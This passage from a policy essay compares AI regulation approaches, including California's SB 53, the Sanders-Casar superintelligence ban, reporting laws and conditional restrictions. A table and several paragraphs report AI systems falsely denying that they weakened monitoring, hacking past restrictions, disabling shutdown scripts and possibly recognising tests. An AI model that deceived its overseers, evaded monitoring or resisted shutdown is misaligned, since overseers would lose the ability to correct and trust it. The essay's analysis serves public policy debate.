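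These figures make a forecast much easier to check afterwards, because investigators can count 50 victims. But they cannot trigger the law, since a law that applied only after 50 deaths would not prevent those deaths. In SB 53, computing power and revenue determine which companies have duties, and the figures define the dangers those companies have to look for. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required a developer to judge before release whether the chance of a critical harm, defined by the bill's own figures, was unreasonable. Nobody had a failure rate to base that judgment on, yet the state could have sued a developer that judged wrongly.

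The words "single incident" may not cover harm that adds up across many small events. If a model helped criminals steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 10,000 small incidents. The same problem would arise if chatbots slowly made many users ill. The omission may be deliberate, because gradual harms give legislators time to respond.

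The definition does not settle which abilities are dangerous, either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis of the bill that an advanced model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic." A rule against the second ability may well block the first, because both require extensive knowledge of biology.

### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

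A trigger based on what a model can do avoids the weaknesses of counting operations, since a small model that can design a virus is as dangerous as a large one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used such triggers in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which they announced on September 3, 2026, and introduced on September 23. Congress has not passed it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass with Republicans in control.

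*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as systems that do better than people at most kinds of mental work, or systems that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. Companies would also have to stop developing "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had written its rules. After that, they would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI.

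The definition of superintelligence had been wider three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On a natural reading, that would have included models already on sale. The introduced version is narrower but still vague. If one official tests a model on 100 cognitive tasks and finds that it beats people at 55, while another uses a different list and finds 45, the model is illegal only by the first list. The result would also change if the officials compared the model with specialists instead of ordinary adults.

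The second definition is clearer, but nobody could safely test it. A tester can check whether a model writes a plausible plan to overthrow a government, but nobody could know for certain whether the model could carry it out unless the catastrophe happened.

Probably for this reason, the sponsors added a ban on systems that show earlier signs of superintelligence. Del Schlangen reported in November in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping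 to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. When the sponsors announced the bill, they also said it would ban systems able to subvert shutdown commands.

The table compares these abilities with what AI systems had shown by late 2026.

| Ability | Do current systems have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Yes, in part. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. |
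| Hacking past restrictions | Yes. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform in July. |
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Possibly. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training. |
| Deceiving humans | Yes. An OpenAI agent falsely denied having weakened the company's monitoring. |
| Modifying its own functions | Yes, if editing its own saved instructions counts. Changing its own weights would require access that developers need not give it. |
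| Subverting shutdown commands | In staged tests. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. |

Some of this evidence comes from systems that companies had not released, but public ones would also have trouble complying. Any popular chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, and one trait is enough for the bill to apply. The sponsors seem to agree. Schlangen quotes their statement that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI." By that description, companies would have to withdraw models that hundreds of millions of people use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill may spare small, specialized programs, but it is hard to see which leading general-purpose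 model would remain legal.

A court could read the list more narrowly. For example, "deceive" might mean deceiving people without being told to, and "automate" might mean automating all of AI research. These readings are sensible, but a company would have to guess which a court would adopt.

Guessing wrong could bring severe penalties. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty," which usually means the government dissolves the company. Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A reckless person knows of a substantial risk and ignores it. An engineer could therefore go to prison for ignoring a risk that a system would display a certain trait, because Congress thinks the trait could lead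 to superintelligence, which might then cause a catastrophe. Each step is uncertain, but the court would examine only the engineer's conduct and the trait.

The ban on possession could also apply to people who have not built a model. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights possesses the model, and may be breaking the law if somebody later shows that it has one of the traits. The ban would also make the bill harder to defend in court than a plain cap on computing power, since the weights may have some protection as speech.

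### A ban on present systems for future harm

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection alone would also count against many accepted laws. Governments control highly enriched uranium, for example, even when it is sealed in a container and harming no one. But people know more about the link between uranium and harm than about the link between automated research and superintelligence. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and physicists can explain why. Nobody can say how much automated research would produce a superintelligence. As Davidson argued, a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the acceleration well before that point.

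The phrase "could lead to" makes this gap easy to miss. A faster chip could lead to superintelligence, and so could a better textbook on machine learning. No observation could show that a trait could not lead to superintelligence, so the phrase does not help anyone decide which traits belong on the list. The six listed traits are specific enough for testers to look for, but Congress would have chosen them based on a forecast, and finding one of them in a model would not test that forecast.

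The sponsors' reasons do not depend on the list alone. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites that summer's incidents and the nearly two weeks OpenAI took to discover one of them. Sanders told reporters that if companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. He also feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. His argument requires only that developers cannot control their current systems and that stronger systems would be harder to control. It does not require proof that superintelligence would be fatal. The UK AI Security Institute's findings on monitoring give some support to the claim that stronger systems would be harder to control.

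The sponsors also say that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development," and OpenAI that it would "halt further development," if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely and they lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. These promises help the sponsors because they show that companies once thought such limits reasonable. But the promises were conditional, and a promise to stop until safeguards are in place supports a conditional rule better than a permanent ban.

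Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, raised a similar objection. He wrote *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) on the day the sponsors announced the bill, before they released its text. He said a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposed a "permanent, unilateral ban" on research into superhuman AI because it was too broad, would leave the United States behind, and could end only if Congress passed another law. He also thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and worried that authoritarians could exploit the rules. He would have liked the sponsors to pay more attention to harms that AI is already causing.

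Marcus's point about acting alone matters because, if developers abroad took over the work, a domestic ban would have all its drawbacks but remove little of the danger. The sponsors want the United States to seek agreements with other countries, but the domestic ban would not depend on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments postpone superintelligence together, potentially for decades, and monitor one another's chips. It argues that governments need some response even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. An agreement would meet the objection about rivals, but it would also remove the last places where anyone could observe what happens without the restriction.

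### Should regulation wait for evidence?

Newsom's demand for an empirical analysis was part of a wider campaign. In 2024 prominent researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and Arvind Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policy should follow from a scientific understanding of AI's risks and that this understanding was still too limited. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar criticism in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, complaining that in 2023 and 2024 some of the people most alarmed about AI had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them."

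Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI and choose what to release. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, so a lack of evidence about an unprecedented harm may only mean that few people have looked for it. Industries have also asked for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did when the link between smoking and cancer was already strong.

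If Casper and his co-authors are right, waiting alone will not produce the missing evidence. They therefore want governments to start with rules that uncover evidence, and list 15 aims for such rules, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. METR's study of Anthropic fits their account, since the company kept most of the best evidence out of the published version.

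The tobacco comparison shares a weakness with other historical examples in this debate, because people remember the industries that turned out to be lying. A company that asks for more research on a harmless product sounds the same as one that is lying. But the argument for gathering evidence depends only on AI companies knowing things the government doesn't, not on their being dishonest.

The earlier example of a new communications service shows what such rules can be worth. Restricting the service for two years caused a loss of 10. If a tenth of the harm was permanent, waiting caused an expected loss of 20 × (1 − 0.9q), where q is the probability that the harm comes to light in time. If q is 30%, the expected loss from waiting is 14.6, and the legislature should restrict the service. If a reporting law raises q to 80%, that loss falls to 5.6, and the legislature should leave the service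 unrestricted and monitor it. The reporting law is worth having if its own burden is less than 4.4, the difference between 5.6 and the loss of 10 from a restriction.

People who oppose strict regulation therefore have a good reason to support disclosure, and many have. After his veto, Newsom asked Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a study, and their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group agreed that policy should rest on evidence, but it counted simulations, controlled tests and experience from other fields as evidence, as well as harm already observed. As an example, it noted that people can know a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

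The report recommended transparency, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It found computing power useful as a first filter for deciding when rules apply, but advised against relying on it alone for most purposes and recommended that officials be able to revise thresholds. The report could not establish whether the most extreme warnings were correct. It concluded that doing nothing would be extremely harmful if they were, so it favored measures that would impose little burden if the warnings proved false.

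### Laws that require information

SB 53 follows much of that advice. Developers must publish their safety plans. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of these incidents involve an actual injury or death. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state can therefore learn about a failure of control before anybody is hurt.

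A reporting rule needs much less proof than a ban. A state that requires a report about deception by AI models has to show only that the information would help someone decide whether deceptive models might kill people, not that they will. If the forecast is wrong, the reports will help to show that.

Compelled disclosure still burdens speech. Courts are more lenient when a state demands facts, such as how long it took someone to notice a disabled monitor, than when it demands a company's opinion of how likely a catastrophe is. SB 53 requires some of both. A legislature that wants its law to survive a court challenge would mainly require companies to disclose events and test results, which are also the information that outsiders can check.

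Self-reporting is limited because companies can report only what they notice and may interpret it generously. Several proposals in Congress would involve outside bodies. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Rep. Trahan, describes a bill that would recognize "independent verification organizations." The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would make developers submit their largest models to a federal testing program. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and developers who refuse would face daily fines. The bill's text, on congress.wiki, would require officials to study whether AI might reach superintelligence or escape human control, and to send Congress a detailed recommendation within 360 days. This resembles the ten-year program on acid rain,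 except that the bill would also penalize anyone who withholds the evidence. The Stop Rogue AI Act is much weaker. Common Dreams reports that it would have a federal agency publish voluntary standards for AI agents.

Outside testing is more intrusive than disclosure. A tester may need access to a model before its release, and a company that must pass the test first is in effect asking for a license. If courts treat what the model writes as speech, they may want the clear criteria and prompt decisions that Mark and Scher expect for licenses. Requiring the company to admit the tester, but letting it release the model whatever the result, would mostly avoid this problem, though the government would lose most of its power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

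### Expiry dates

A legislature can also reduce the harm from a mistaken forecast by limiting how long the law lasts. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has no end date. It ends when the new department has its staff and has set its rules, so it could last for years if Congress did not fund the department or the department could not agree on rules. The pause could end or continue without any change in the danger. If it lapsed after 18 months unless Congress voted again, the people who want to continue it would have to justify doing so.

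In 1994, Congress banned the manufacture of certain semiautomatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years and ordered a study of the effects. A 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, led by the criminologist Christopher Koper, concluded that if Congress renewed the ban, its effects on gun violence would probably be small and perhaps too small to measure reliably. When the ten years ended, Congress had to decide whether to renew the ban even though the data had not settled the argument over its effects, and it let the ban lapse.

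The evidence might be better for a compute threshold. When the threshold expired, regulators would have years of test results from models just below it, and could check whether any had shown the abilities it was meant to catch. They would know less about larger models if the law had banned them, but a law that only required testing would have produced results for those models too.

### Restrictions that begin with a failed test

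Some proposals delay restrictions until somebody finds evidence of danger. A law might let a company train and sell a model unless a test shows, for example, that it helps novices make a biological weapon. When the legislature chooses the test, it predicts in general terms which models would be dangerous, and the test results are then used to decide whether that prediction applies to a particular model.

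Marcus prefers a stricter version from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Developers could continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. To build more powerful systems, they would have to "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough control over them. Marcus likes that this gives companies an incentive to meet that condition, which a permanent ban would not.

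These two rules place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Testers can prove that a model can help someone make a weapon, but they can never prove that it can't, because a cleverer user might succeed later. If the government has to find the danger, it will miss a hidden ability, while if the developer has to show that the ability is absent, even a harmless model may never pass. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without a dangerous result rule out only a rate above about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million independent trials, and the trials would not be independent if the model could recognize a test. Marcus's rule could therefore work as either an inspection or a ban, depending on what the authority means by "high assurance."

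The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, is more flexible. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the means to obey such an order. Requiring them to build those means is easy to defend even on weak evidence, because it keeps open the option of acting later. The power to give the order is harder to defend if the law does not define "too dangerous", since an official could use it against a model whose answers the administration dislikes. Specifying which test results permit an order would reduce that risk.

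Amodei moved toward conditional restrictions during 2026. In January he wanted governments to begin with transparency laws, which he hoped would show how serious the risks were and allow narrower rules later. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause.

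The proposed wait addresses the same danger as the first trait on the Sanders and Casar list, but it delays automated research instead of banning it. It would give testers two or three months to find a problem before a model shapes its successor, though each new generation of models would arrive that much later even if the fear is mistaken. Sixty days may be too short to find a subtle flaw, and the value of the delay depends almost entirely on what the testers do with it. Large companies, including the one Amodei runs, can also bear the delay more easily than small ones. But a legislature would need much less evidence to justify a 60-day wait than a permanent ban.

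Any conditional rule needs a tester who can safely report bad news. OpenAI's case shows what can happen otherwise. Its rules set conditions for when the company must add safeguards or stop, and its own Preparedness team judged whether a model had met them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, its most dangerous rating, in one of its systems. The following week, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had dismantled the team, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI.
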